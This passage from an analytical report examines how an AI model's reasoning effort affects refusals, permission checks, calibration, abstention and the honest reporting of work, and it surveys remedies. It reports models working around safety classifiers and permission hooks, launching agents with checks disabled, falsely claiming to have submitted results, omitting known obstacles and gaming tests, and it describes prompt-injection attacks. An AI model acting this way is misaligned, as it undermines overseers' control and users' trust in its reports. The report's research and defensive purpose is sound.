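These results would be compatible if thinking matters mainly when a model has to infer the harm. A model can recognize an openly harmful request as it reads, but it may need to reason to see harm that becomes apparent only when it combines several facts. In terms of metareasoning theory, a check is more valuable when the first judgment is more likely to be wrong.

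The experiments by Fu and colleagues support this account. The models almost always responded safely to stated requests, and more effort helped more on puzzles that took more steps to solve. In percentage points, effort also helped more in longer texts, partly because there was more room to improve. With no added text, raising effort from low to high cut GPT-oss-120b's unsafe responses from 28% to 8%, a reduction of about 70%. At 64,000 tokens, it cut them from 88% to 37%, or by about 60%, so the proportional reduction was slightly smaller with the longer text.

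Anthropic's figures fit poorly with the theory that thinking matters more when a request is less explicit. Thinking reduced Opus 4.6's harmful responses by about 45% on the standard test but only 16% on the harder one, which used less explicit requests. All four Claude models show a smaller proportional benefit on the harder test, or none. The two tests also differ in language and in how Anthropic wrote the prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explicitness.

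The prompts that Ri and colleagues used don't easily fit this explanation either. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful ones, so they can't all have been obviously harmful to it, yet thinking didn't help.

A narrower version of the theory fits better, in which reasoning helps a model combine information but doesn't help with suspicious wording as such. A model may see the harm in a politely or vaguely worded request on a single reading, whereas it has to put together facts scattered through a long document. This is still a guess, because the effort experiment covered only two models from one family, and that family became more prone to refuse with thinking even on ordinary prompts. Running the scattered-text test and the harmless puzzles on Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off would help to distinguish an improved ability to combine information from a general tendency to refuse.

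### When the model itself skips the thinking

Testers chose the mode or effort level in all of these comparisons. The results therefore don't show how often a model choosing its own effort would skip thinking on harmful requests, or whether it would do so when thinking would have helped.

The results suggest that the main risk is a harmless-looking question at the end of a long document, because a model that judges by appearances may skip reasoning about it. Skipping written reasoning probably does little harm when the request is plainly harmful, if the model decides how to treat such requests while reading them.

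Long conversations may have the same problem. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation, or helped before establishing what the user wanted. In child safety tests without a system prompt, it responded safely to 99.9% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. A conversation offers more chances to fail, and Anthropic graded the two tests differently, so the gap between these figures overstates the difference in the model's behavior. Still, Anthropic warns in its guidance that thinking per request tends to shrink as conversations grow. If that happens in these tests, less thinking could be part of the cause.

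Developers could investigate this with tests they already run. They could take the harmful prompts where the model sometimes thinks and sometimes doesn't, and compare its answers with and without thinking. They would need to do the same for harmless prompts, because otherwise a model that was merely more cautious after thinking would seem better at spotting harm.

### Permission and irreversible actions

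Agents also need to check that their actions are authorized, because a legitimate task can lead to an action the user never approved. There is less evidence on whether they make this check than on refusals, and the available figures don't isolate the effect of thinking.

Agents seem to refuse malicious tasks less reliably than chat models refuse harmful questions. Anthropic tested 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, ten times each, and Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. It completed 98.4% of comparable legitimate requests. When it could operate a computer directly, it refused 85.7% of harmful tasks. The equivalent results for Opus and Sonnet models are averages over runs with and without thinking.

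These tests measure whether an agent rejects a harmful assignment, but not whether it checks its permissions while carrying out a legitimate one. Prompt injection attacks come closer to testing that. An attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent has to recognize that the instruction didn't come from its user. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 such attacks in 37 scenarios, with aims that included deleting data and making unintended payments. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% of the time against Opus 5. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5. All the models used extended thinking, so the test doesn't show how much their resistance depends on it.

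Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models, and it found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, which are scripts meant to approve or block an agent's actions. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic says these actions served the user's task, not a separate goal, and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That rate is low, but an organization whose agents produced a million responses could still see almost 100 such cases.

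Haste may not explain what these agents did, because an agent can also reason at length about how to get around an obstacle. More effort doesn't guarantee restraint. At max effort, GLM-5.2 removed a commit that it had left alone in a lower-effort run.

A useful experiment would give an agent a cleanup task in which some of the files turn out to fall outside the user's instructions. Researchers could record whether the agent asks before deleting them, and whether it thought on that turn. The agent would usually discover the problem from a tool result, and Claude may skip thinking on such turns at any effort level.

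## Does less thinking remove hedging and admissions of uncertainty?

Before an agent can ask whether to delete a file, it has to detect that the deletion might be a mistake. Detecting this can take a lot of thinking even though the question takes only a sentence, so hedging may depend on thinking. When an answer lacks a warning, the model may have failed to detect the uncertainty, or it may have detected it and left it out. More thinking could fix a failure to detect uncertainty, but not necessarily a failure to report it.

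### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each. If only 60 answers are right instead of 90, it is overconfident, and a user who trusts its stated confidence will see four times as many errors as expected. For numerical estimates, a model can give a range instead, and a calibrated model's 95% ranges contain the true value 95% of the time.

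Abstention means declining to give a definite answer when the model doesn't know it or the question doesn't have one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight. Suppose 20 of 100 questions lack necessary information like this, and a model declines to answer 12 of those and 5 of the other 80. It has declined 60% of the unanswerable questions and withheld five answers it could have given. Both figures matter, as they do for refusals.

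### The effort test in SciResearch-Eval

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests whether agents know how far to trust their own measurements. The agent receives a plate of unknown material, the data from one heating experiment and a program that simulates heat flow. The agent can run four more experiments. It then reports how well the plate conducts heat, stores heat and loses heat to the air, with a 95% range for each.

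In 38 of the tasks, the simulator leaves out something real, such as a glued joint inside the plate or heat escaping through its sides. An agent can fit the data closely and still get the wrong answer. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so the researchers know the true values exactly.

On a logarithmic scale, each range scores

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which it misses the truth.

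Lower is better. The table shows some scores when the true conductivity is 0.70.

| Reported range | Contains the truth? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 0.80–1.75 | No | 2.66 |
| 1.15–1.25 | No | 8.66 |

A vague range therefore scores worse than a precise one, but a confident mistake scores worst of all.

Before running the effort test, the researchers preregistered two predictions. Claude Opus 5.5 would score better at max effort than at its default, and at max it would no longer be worse than GPT-6 Astra at its default. Both predictions held. The other comparisons are secondary, and the researchers added several of them later. In the table, coverage is the share of true values inside the stated ranges, and tokens are the median output per attempt.

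| Model | Setting | Coverage | Score compared with default | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | default | 94% | – | 3,300 |
| | max | 100% | 2.1× better | 19,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low | 80% | 12× worse | 2,800 |
| | medium | 85% | 5.5× worse | 4,100 |
| | default | 99% | – | 20,800 |
| | max | 98% | 1.4× worse | 98,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | default (medium) | 62% | – | 3,500 |
| | high | 76% | 2.9× better | 5,100 |
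| | extra high | 97% | 28× better | 47,200 |
| | max | 93% | 23× better | 75,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | default (high) | 56% | – | 2,700 |
| | max | 89% | 7.7× better | 86,100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | default (medium) | 49% | – | 7,400 |
| | max | 90% | 11× better | 95,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | default (no thinking) | 39% | – | 8,200 |
| | thinking | 45% | No detectable change | 12,200 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | default (high) | 20% | – | 15,900 |
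| | extra high | 17% | No detectable change | 20,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | default (no thinking) | 22% | – | 800 |
| | thinking | 21% | No detectable change | 8,200 |

Turning effort down made the newer Claude models much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. At low effort, one in five true values fell outside ranges that Fable 5.2 had called 95% certain, compared with one in a hundred at its default effort. Opus 5.5 made most of its improvement between high and extra high effort, where its output grew ninefold.

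Thinking for longer did not help every model. Gemma wrote ten times as much with thinking on and gained nothing. Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer are weaker evidence because they wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much at the higher setting. Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers tested only at its default, wrote about 70,000 tokens per attempt and reached 38% coverage, while GPT-6 Astra reached 94% with 3,300 tokens. Many non-default settings had only one run per task, and all the tasks concern heat flow, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other work.

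### Why wider ranges don't explain the improvement

With more effort, Opus gave narrower ranges that contained the truth more often, so its coverage didn't rise just because it made every range wider. A range can't score lower than its own width, and Opus averaged 0.028 at extra high effort, so the top of a typical range was at most about 7% above the bottom. At default effort, the gap was roughly 17%. Scores also improved on control tasks, where the simulator was adequate and wider ranges would only have made the scores worse.

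Asking for more caution didn't help either. Weston and colleagues told the three Claude 5.5 models, at default effort, that their ranges assumed a correct simulator and should be wider to allow for its errors. Coverage changed by no more than a point for any model.

Effort changed how often the model found the problem. Opus named the missing physics in 35% of attempts at default effort, 65% at high and 92% at extra high. Two language models judged this without knowing which model had written each conclusion. Even at default effort, Opus's ranges contained the true value 77% of the time when it named the missing physics. Its ranges at that effort contained the true value 62% of the time overall, which implies about 54% when it didn't name the missing physics.

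Even when Opus named the problem, it fell well short of 95%, because it also had to act on it. In one practice task, the plate conducted heat better as it got hotter, while the simulator assumed constant conductivity. Opus ran only experiments that heated the plate strongly, and reported 1.2 with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The true value at room temperature was 0.70, and extrapolating two of Opus's results to zero heating gives 0.71. Astra also ran experiments with less heating, and reported 0.70 with a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

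Every agent in this test had to state a range, so the test measures how well agents hedge when asked. It doesn't show whether a model would volunteer a warning in ordinary use, where users usually ask only for the answer.

### When more reasoning means fewer admissions

Tests with unanswerable questions suggest the opposite. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lacked a necessary detail, and others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Giving them more reasoning tokens raised their accuracy on answerable problems but generally made them even worse at abstaining.

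The models often expressed doubt about the problem in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer, sometimes inventing the missing detail. They failed to report the doubt, so we can't expect more reasoning to fix this.

The likely cause is grading that gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, whose developers released a version of the model after each stage of training. The models abstained less often after the stage that rewarded automatically checkable answers. This evidence is from 2025, the models are old, and the language model that graded the responses matched human labels only 88% of the time. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* cites another study with the same finding, and newer work on small models is consistent with it.

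The newer work, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), compared reasoning models from six families with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas the instruction-trained versions were better at abstaining overall. This happened even though the prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain and stop reasoning if it was.

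The reasoning models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning. Some of these early mentions may only have repeated the warning in the prompt. In other cases the model guessed the missing value, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and calculated from that.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models to abstain, using three different rewards. All three counted declining an unanswerable question as correct. One rewarded only correctness, and another also subtracted 0.0001 for each reasoning token beyond a short allowance. The third was their own:

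reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correctness − 0.5 × share of the reasoning that follows the first mention of missing information.

If a model mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and then abstains at the end, its reward is 0.625 because three quarters of its reasoning came after the mention. It would have received 1 if it had stopped at sentence 10.

| Training reward | Reasoning tokens on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions (points) |
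|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | −2 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | −9 |
| Correctness and early stopping | 591 | −3 |

Abstention improved under all three rewards, by about 17.5 points on average. With the length penalty, models cut their reasoning on unanswerable questions by four fifths and still abstained more than before. But the models rewarded only for correctness also improved while reasoning for almost as long as the originals, so the improvement must come largely from rewarding abstention, not from shortening the reasoning. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, which could have taught the models to decline too readily. The small losses on answerable questions suggest that this effect was minor, except perhaps under the length penalty.

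Models can also reason more briefly and get better at abstaining without retraining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a method that guides models to recognize and decline unanswerable questions. With this method, models declined more of these questions and used 30–50% fewer tokens on them, with little change in accuracy on answerable ones.

These results may be compatible with SciResearch-Eval. When a question leaves out a dog's weight, the omission is apparent from the question itself, so reasoning beyond the first few sentences mostly gives the model a chance to justify answering anyway. A glued joint inside a plate shows up only in the pattern of errors across several experiments, so a model that stops early misses it. On this account, thinking helps when the reason for doubt is hard to find and may hurt when it is obvious. But the experiments also used different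 generations of models, and the older and open-weight models run at higher settings in SciResearch-Eval gained nothing from them. Running the unanswerable questions on Opus 5.5 at each effort level would help separate the two explanations.

### Leaving out known obstacles

Agents also have to admit when they haven't finished a job. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

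OpenAI compared different models rather than effort levels, so any difference in the models' training could explain the omissions. Less thinking is also a possible cause, since OpenAI says the new models get better results with fewer output tokens.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the system card's finding that the models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work", so they apparently knew about the obstacles they left out. That would explain why instructions helped here, while a request for wider ranges did nothing for the Claude 5.5 models. An instruction can get a model to report a doubt it already has, but it can't easily make the model notice a problem it has missed.

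A model can report its work falsely even at high effort. In SciResearch-Eval, Opus 5.5 at max effort used up its allowance of input tokens in 33 of 198 attempts, then failed to submit its results on the one turn it had left. In 16 of those 33, it still wrote that it had submitted them, or something similar. The researchers had set the limit, and when they doubled it, 22 of the 33 attempts ended in a submission. But a tight limit doesn't explain the false reports. At default effort the model always submitted, so there is no rate of false reports to compare with.

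### When the model decides how much to think

Researchers or developers set the effort level or changed the training in all of these experiments. None of them compares hedging on turns where the model chose to think with hedging on turns where it chose not to. The details that Claude Code made up on turns without reasoning suggest a connection, but there are too few transcripts to establish one.

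The settings in SciResearch-Eval show how much the model's choice of how much to think could matter. Sonnet 5.5 ran at high effort by default, yet it wrote a median of only 2,700 tokens per attempt, and nearly half of the true values fell outside its ranges. A user who had picked "high" to be safe would still have received confident errors. The experiment doesn't show whether Sonnet did better on the attempts where it thought more.

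Weston and colleagues could check this with their existing data, since they ran every task three times at default effort and recorded the output. If the longer runs of the same task had better ranges, that would suggest that the model's choice of how much to think affects its hedging. It would be weak evidence, though, since a run may be long because it went badly.

A cleaner experiment would use matched pairs of short questions, such as the dog medicine question with the dog's weight included and with it left out. Researchers would run each version many times at a single effort level and compare how often the model asked for the missing weight when it did and didn't think first. The complete versions would show whether thinking just made the model less likely to answer, even when nothing was missing. Whenever the model gave a dose without the weight, the researchers could ask in a copy of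 the conversation whether the question had lacked anything. That follow-up might itself create doubt, so they would also need to ask it about the complete versions.

For agents, the most relevant turn is the last one, when the model tells the user what it did. An agent often writes this report right after a tool result, when Claude may skip thinking. Researchers could remove a file that the task requires and compare how often the report mentions that it is missing when the model thinks first and when it doesn't. The log would show whether the agent had tried to open the file and so found it missing.

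## How can checking be kept when the model sets its own effort?

An agent's log can show that its report didn't mention a missing file, but usually only after the user has relied on the report. To prevent such failures, something has to trigger the check before then, and that trigger should not depend on the judgment that led the model to skip the check. The main remedies differ in what triggers the check and what they require.

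| Remedy | What triggers the check | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation after failure | A failed test from outside the model | A reliable test, and a task the agent can start over |
| Selective verification | A program that predicts whether a check would help | Records of past checks and their results |
| Risk-controlled stopping | A confidence threshold | Known answers to questions like the future ones |
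| Mandatory checks and minimum effort | A fixed rule | Someone to say in advance which actions need a check |
| A different training reward | Habits the model learned in training | A way to detect skipped checks during training |

### Retrying after a failed test

Sun and colleagues evaluated a policy they call naïve laddering, in which the agent first attempts a task at its lowest effort level with reasoning on. If an external test rejects the result, the agent starts over at its highest level. The model doesn't have to judge how hard the task is, which it does poorly.

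Laddering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and lowered the cost by 17.4% compared with always using the highest effort level. All eight models solved more tasks, but four cost more to run, including DeepSeek V4 Flash at 88% more, because failed first attempts add to the cost.

Part of this gain is built into the comparison. The researchers combined recorded runs instead of running the policy live, and counted a task as solved if either the lowest-effort or the highest-effort run had passed, so laddering could never score below the highest level alone. Laddering also had two attempts, while the fixed setting had one. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used recorded runs from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, to give every policy a second attempt after a failure. The table shows success rates and average cost per task. The two levels were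 high and max for GLM-5.2, and low and extra high for the others.

| Model | Lower level twice | Laddering | Higher level twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
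| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

For four of the five models, laddering beat two lower-level attempts by at least 15 points, so the extra effort helped, not just the extra attempt. Two higher-level attempts solved the most tasks but cost 12% to 60% more than laddering.

All of this depends on the test, which here was the benchmark's own grader, the same one that decided whether the task counted as solved. On Terminal-Bench, the retry solved about ten tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed at low effort. If the test had accepted half of the failed attempts, about five of those tasks would have stayed unsolved, and the success rate would have dropped to about 83%, the same as always using the highest effort level.

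Agents' own tests are a poor substitute for tests written by someone else. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own test passing, the work passed hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, and only 24.5% of the time if the previous stage had failed. Among runs of the same stage, the work passed hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's test passed and 47.9% when it failed, so the agent's test barely predicted the hidden result. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that the agent that writes the code typically also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs and interprets the failures. Laddering should use tests that someone else wrote, because one misunderstanding by the agent can affect all of these steps.

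Laddering also depends on the failed attempt doing no lasting harm. That holds when an agent can discard a bad copy of a program, but not when it has already sent an email. The test also catches only the problems it checks for, so a function that works but leaks passwords wouldn't trigger a retry unless the test checked for leaks.

### Rechecking only some answers

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, used a small program called a gate to decide which finished answers a model should recheck. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 2,000 mathematics problems and check every answer, and recorded which checks repaired a mistake. They then trained the gate to predict such repairs from the problem, the attempt, and details such as the attempt's length and whether it had hit the token limit. If the gate's score for an answer passes a threshold, the system asks the model to run at least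 two checks suited to the answer, such as substituting it back into an equation, and to change the answer only if a check fails.

The next table shows what happened when the model checked every answer, without a gate. The two middle columns are calculated from the published accuracy and harmful-flip figures. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

| Questions | Correct before checking | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after checking |
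|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.0% | 46% | 3.7% | 75.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 19% | 1.3% | 93.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5% | 8% | 7.8% | 72.3% |

Telling a model to double-check everything can make it less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, the check was about as likely to make a correct answer wrong as to correct a wrong one. Correct answers were three times as common, so accuracy fell by four points, with 5.94% of all answers changing from correct to wrong.

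With the gate, the model checked 48% of its answers on MATH-500. Harmful flips fell from 2.2% of all answers to 1.0%, and checking used 27% fewer tokens. Accuracy was 76.3%, not reliably different from the 75.5% it reached when it checked every answer. On GSM8K, the model checked only 3% of its answers, accuracy rose to 94.5%, and there were no harmful flips.

However, the gate mostly learned to recognize answers that the token limit had cut off. First attempts were limited to 4,096 tokens, and 45% of those on MATH-500 reached the limit. On GSM8K, checking raised accuracy on the 38 cut-off attempts from 15.8% to 52.6%, but lowered it on completed attempts from 95.7% to 94.6%. Doubling the token limit for the first attempt worked about as well as the gate, with 76.0% accuracy on MATH-500 and 28% fewer tokens in total. Dip and colleagues recommend setting a good limit first and adding selective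 checks only if there is another reason for them, such as keeping records of changed answers.

A gate trained to spot cut-off answers would probably accept an answer from a model that skipped thinking, because the answer looks finished. This is a serious limitation when the model sets its own effort. To catch skipped thinking, a gate would need training on completed answers written with and without thinking. Rechecking also fails when the model has a misconception that affects both the solution and the check.

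### Setting a limit on errors from stopping early

Neither laddering nor a gate keeps errors below a chosen rate. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) derives a stopping rule from the error rate an operator is willing to accept. After each paragraph of reasoning, a program outside the model elicits the answer the model would give at that point and calculates a confidence score, for example from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

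The rule has two thresholds. When confidence reaches the upper one, the model stops and answers. The lower threshold is a minimum that rises as the reasoning gets longer, and if confidence falls below it, the model gives up. This saves tokens on problems that the model would never have solved. The operator sets both thresholds in advance:

1. Collect questions with known answers. Record the model's answer and confidence at each point in its full reasoning.
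2. For each possible upper threshold, calculate the share of questions on which the model would have stopped with a wrong answer.
3. Add a safety margin, because a threshold can look better on a small sample than it really is. Reject the threshold if the total exceeds the acceptable error rate.
4. From the thresholds that remain, pick the one that wastes the least reasoning.
5. Keep that upper threshold and choose the lower one in the same way. The error to limit is now giving up on a question that the model would have gone on to answer correctly.

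The safety margin for n questions is

margin = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. An operator who accepts 10% errors can therefore use only thresholds with an error rate of 6.1% or less in the sample. To guarantee 5%, the operator would need about 600 questions even if the threshold made no mistakes on any of them. In 40 random splits of a set of competition problems, the margin kept errors on new questions below the chosen rate. Without it, many runs exceeded the rate.

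The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the sample, that the error rate moves in only one direction as a threshold changes, and that adding the lower threshold doesn't raise the error rate of the upper one. Strictly, the margin is valid only for one threshold fixed beforehand, but the researchers searched through many without enlarging it. The guarantee also counts every mistake equally, so all the permitted errors could fall on the questions where a mistake does the most harm.

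*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) includes an example that shows how a new kind of task can break the guarantee. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens about a puzzle whose answer was 109. At successive interruptions, it answered 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. It had the right answer after 512 tokens and spent the rest of its reasoning confirming it. Calibrating on puzzles of this length could produce a rule that treats 512 tokens as a safe stopping point. On a harder problem, the model might still have a wrong answer at that point.

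Dong and colleagues measured this effect with two simpler kinds of stopping rule, a fixed token budget and a small trained classifier. They set each rule to lose at most 5% of questions, where a lost question is one that the model would have answered correctly with its full reasoning. On the kind of task used for calibration, average losses were at most 3.6%. When they applied the rules to other tasks, each kind of rule exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 cases, and the worst case lost half the questions. Nearly all of these failures occurred when a rule calibrated on a task with short reasoning was applied to one with longer reasoning. Recalibrating on the new task brought average losses below 5% in every case. Recalibration takes at least 59 questions with known answers, fewer than the formula above requires because the statistical test is tighter.

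Wang and colleagues got more reassuring results when they moved their rule between mathematics and science questions, though the lower threshold became unreliable when problems got longer. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) describes a method that adapts while the model is in use, but the method's guarantee still holds only if new questions resemble the old ones.

Dong and colleagues applied the same measure to AdaptThink, a model that learned on mathematics problems when to skip thinking, by comparing it with the model it came from. AdaptThink lost fewer than 5% of questions on two mathematics tests but 9.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Its overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only one point lower, so it must have gained almost as many questions as it lost, and much of the 9.5% could be chance. Even so, an operator who relied on the mathematics results would not have expected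 the higher figure on MMLU-Pro.

A more basic limitation is that stopping rules can only end reasoning, so they can't make a model start thinking or continue after it has decided to answer. They also need access to the reasoning as it happens, so customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, who can't see the raw text, would have to rely on the companies to apply them.

### Taking the decision away from the model

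Models differ greatly in how often they test their own work. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs that came with a demonstration script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the script at least once in every trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80% of trials, GPT-5 in 53% and Gemini Flash in none. These are older models, but the remedy doesn't depend on the model. The harness, the program that carries out an agent's tool calls, can run the script itself every time and reject work that fails.

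A harness can also enforce reading before editing by refusing any edit to a file the agent hasn't recently opened. In Vanik's Claude Code logs, this rule would have blocked a third of the edits in mid-March. Both rules use few tokens, mostly for one file or one test result, and neither requires the model to recognize that a check is needed.

A rule can guarantee that the agent opens the file, but not that it uses what it finds there. Mandatory tests have a similar weakness. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that agents with access to the tests passed them by putting the tested behavior into a throwaway demo, while the software library the user had requested was unused or missing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites other cases of agents memorizing test inputs or altering tests that conflicted with the specification. An operator can make these workarounds harder by keeping some tests where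 the agent can't read or edit them.

Operators can also set a minimum effort level for tasks where errors could do serious harm. Applying a high minimum to every task is expensive. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the highest level could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Suppose extra-high effort costs 4.5 times as much as low effort, and one task in a hundred could do serious harm. Running only those tasks at extra high and the rest at low raises the total bill by 3.5% over running everything at low. Running every task at extra high raises it by 350%.

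One good reason to expect a minimum effort level to help is that Claude Opus 5.5 gave much better uncertainty estimates at extra-high effort. But Claude may skip thinking on some requests even at high effort, so a high-effort minimum makes thinking more likely without guaranteeing it.

The danger may also appear only partway through a task, for example when a routine cleanup leads to a permanent deletion. Anthropic notes that changing the effort level mid-conversation invalidates the cache, the stored processing of earlier text, so the customer pays to process that text again. A harness can avoid this by adding a request for careful thought to the newest message, but the effect depends on the wording. Requiring a backup or a person's approval seems safer for irreversible actions, because those protections work even if the model doesn't think at all. However, somebody has to anticipate which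 actions need them.

### Making a skipped check costly in training

A model with better habits might also check in situations that no rule anticipated. Under a reward for correctness with a length penalty, an agent that edits a file without reading it and happens to get the edit right scores higher than one that reads the file first. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reverses this by penalizing specific bad actions, such as changing something before reading it, and rewarding the agent for completing the required step. A simple program detects both, so the method doesn't rely on another model's judgment.

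In simulated system administration and customer service, small models trained only on results learned to do the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every run. With the penalties and credits, violations fell almost to zero and success rates stayed high. On real command-line tasks, Qwen3-4B's harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. But it solved only about one task in ten under either reward, so this test can't show whether the penalty interferes with tasks the model can do.

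A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. When Li and Shi removed the reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every training run. They recommend keeping that reward as the main incentive, pairing each penalty with a credit, and showing the model a few examples of correct behavior early on. They also advise penalizing bad actions, not inaction. Skipping a check is a kind of inaction, so the penalty has to apply to the edit an agent makes without reading first.

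The penalty for skipping a check should equal the expected harm. Suppose that editing without reading adds a 1% chance of an error as bad as 100 failed tasks. The penalty should then be 1, the same size as the reward for completing the task. At the example rate of 0.0001 per token, reading 500 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.05, so the agent would learn to read before editing. However, someone would have to estimate the harm for each kind of action, which isn't necessary with a single fixed penalty that treats all actions alike.

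Penalizing wrong answers directly would cover every kind of mistake the grader can detect, but it can backfire. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) analyze a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −λ for a wrong one. Answering has a higher expected reward than not answering only if the chance of being right exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is about 99% for a penalty of 100. A weak model's chance is lower than this on hard problems, so training can teach it to stop answering before it has had enough practice to improve. If there is a token limit, the model can also avoid the penalty by using up its tokens before it answers.

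Chen and Li therefore train for correctness first, then use a calibrated threshold to withhold answers that contain many words to which the model assigned low probability. On one set of hard mathematics problems, this lowered Qwen3-8B's wrong submissions from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%. Going by their figures, correct submissions also fell, from about 29% to 17%. That may be worthwhile where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, but like other calibrated rules, the threshold can become unreliable when the kind of problem changes.

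### Checks performed only for show

A reward for checking can produce checks that accomplish nothing. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes training a judge that decides whether an agent completed its task on a computer. Rewarding only correct verdicts would give a lucky guess the same score as a verdict based on evidence, so the reward also depends on whether the judge probed the computer at least once. A pointless probe meets that condition as well as a useful one does.

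*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studies this problem in a setting where each step's true quality can be calculated. When the grader was too lenient, training taught the model to pad its work. The grader's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Some reasoning that looks like checking may already be empty. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 314 responses containing steps that its method had flagged as confabulated, meaning that the model had apparently already settled on its answer. These steps made up 30.9% of the reasoning on average, and the answer never changed during them. A real check also leaves the answer unchanged when it confirms a correct one, but if even 5% of the responses had included a revision, the answer would have changed in about 16 of them. The result applies only to the flagged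 steps, so it doesn't show what share of all checks are empty.

Trainers could reward a model for what its checks find, so that it gets no reward for only appearing to check. For example, they could plant mistakes in training tasks and reward the model for correcting them. However, the model might learn to look only for the kinds of mistakes that trainers plant.

### What thinking-token counts can reveal

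Anthropic reports the number of thinking tokens in each response, counted from the raw reasoning even when the text is hidden. In its example, 312 of 348 output tokens are thinking tokens. An operator can use this count to see how often the model skips thinking, on which kinds of requests, and whether that changes after an update. Vanik's analysis of Claude Code lacked this information.

A token count doesn't show how the model used the tokens. Two thousand tokens might contain a careful check or the same calculation repeated several times. The average might fall because the model has stopped checking, but also because its wording is terser, the requests are easier or a better model needs fewer steps. To separate these explanations, an operator could rerun the same set of requests after each update and compare errors as well as tokens.

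Thinking-token counts could also trigger a check. If an agent is about to delete files and has used no thinking tokens that turn, the harness could hold the action until the model reconsiders it or a person approves it. This would take almost no extra computation and no access to the reasoning, but the idea is untested. It would also miss an agent that wrote a thousand tokens about something other than the deletion.
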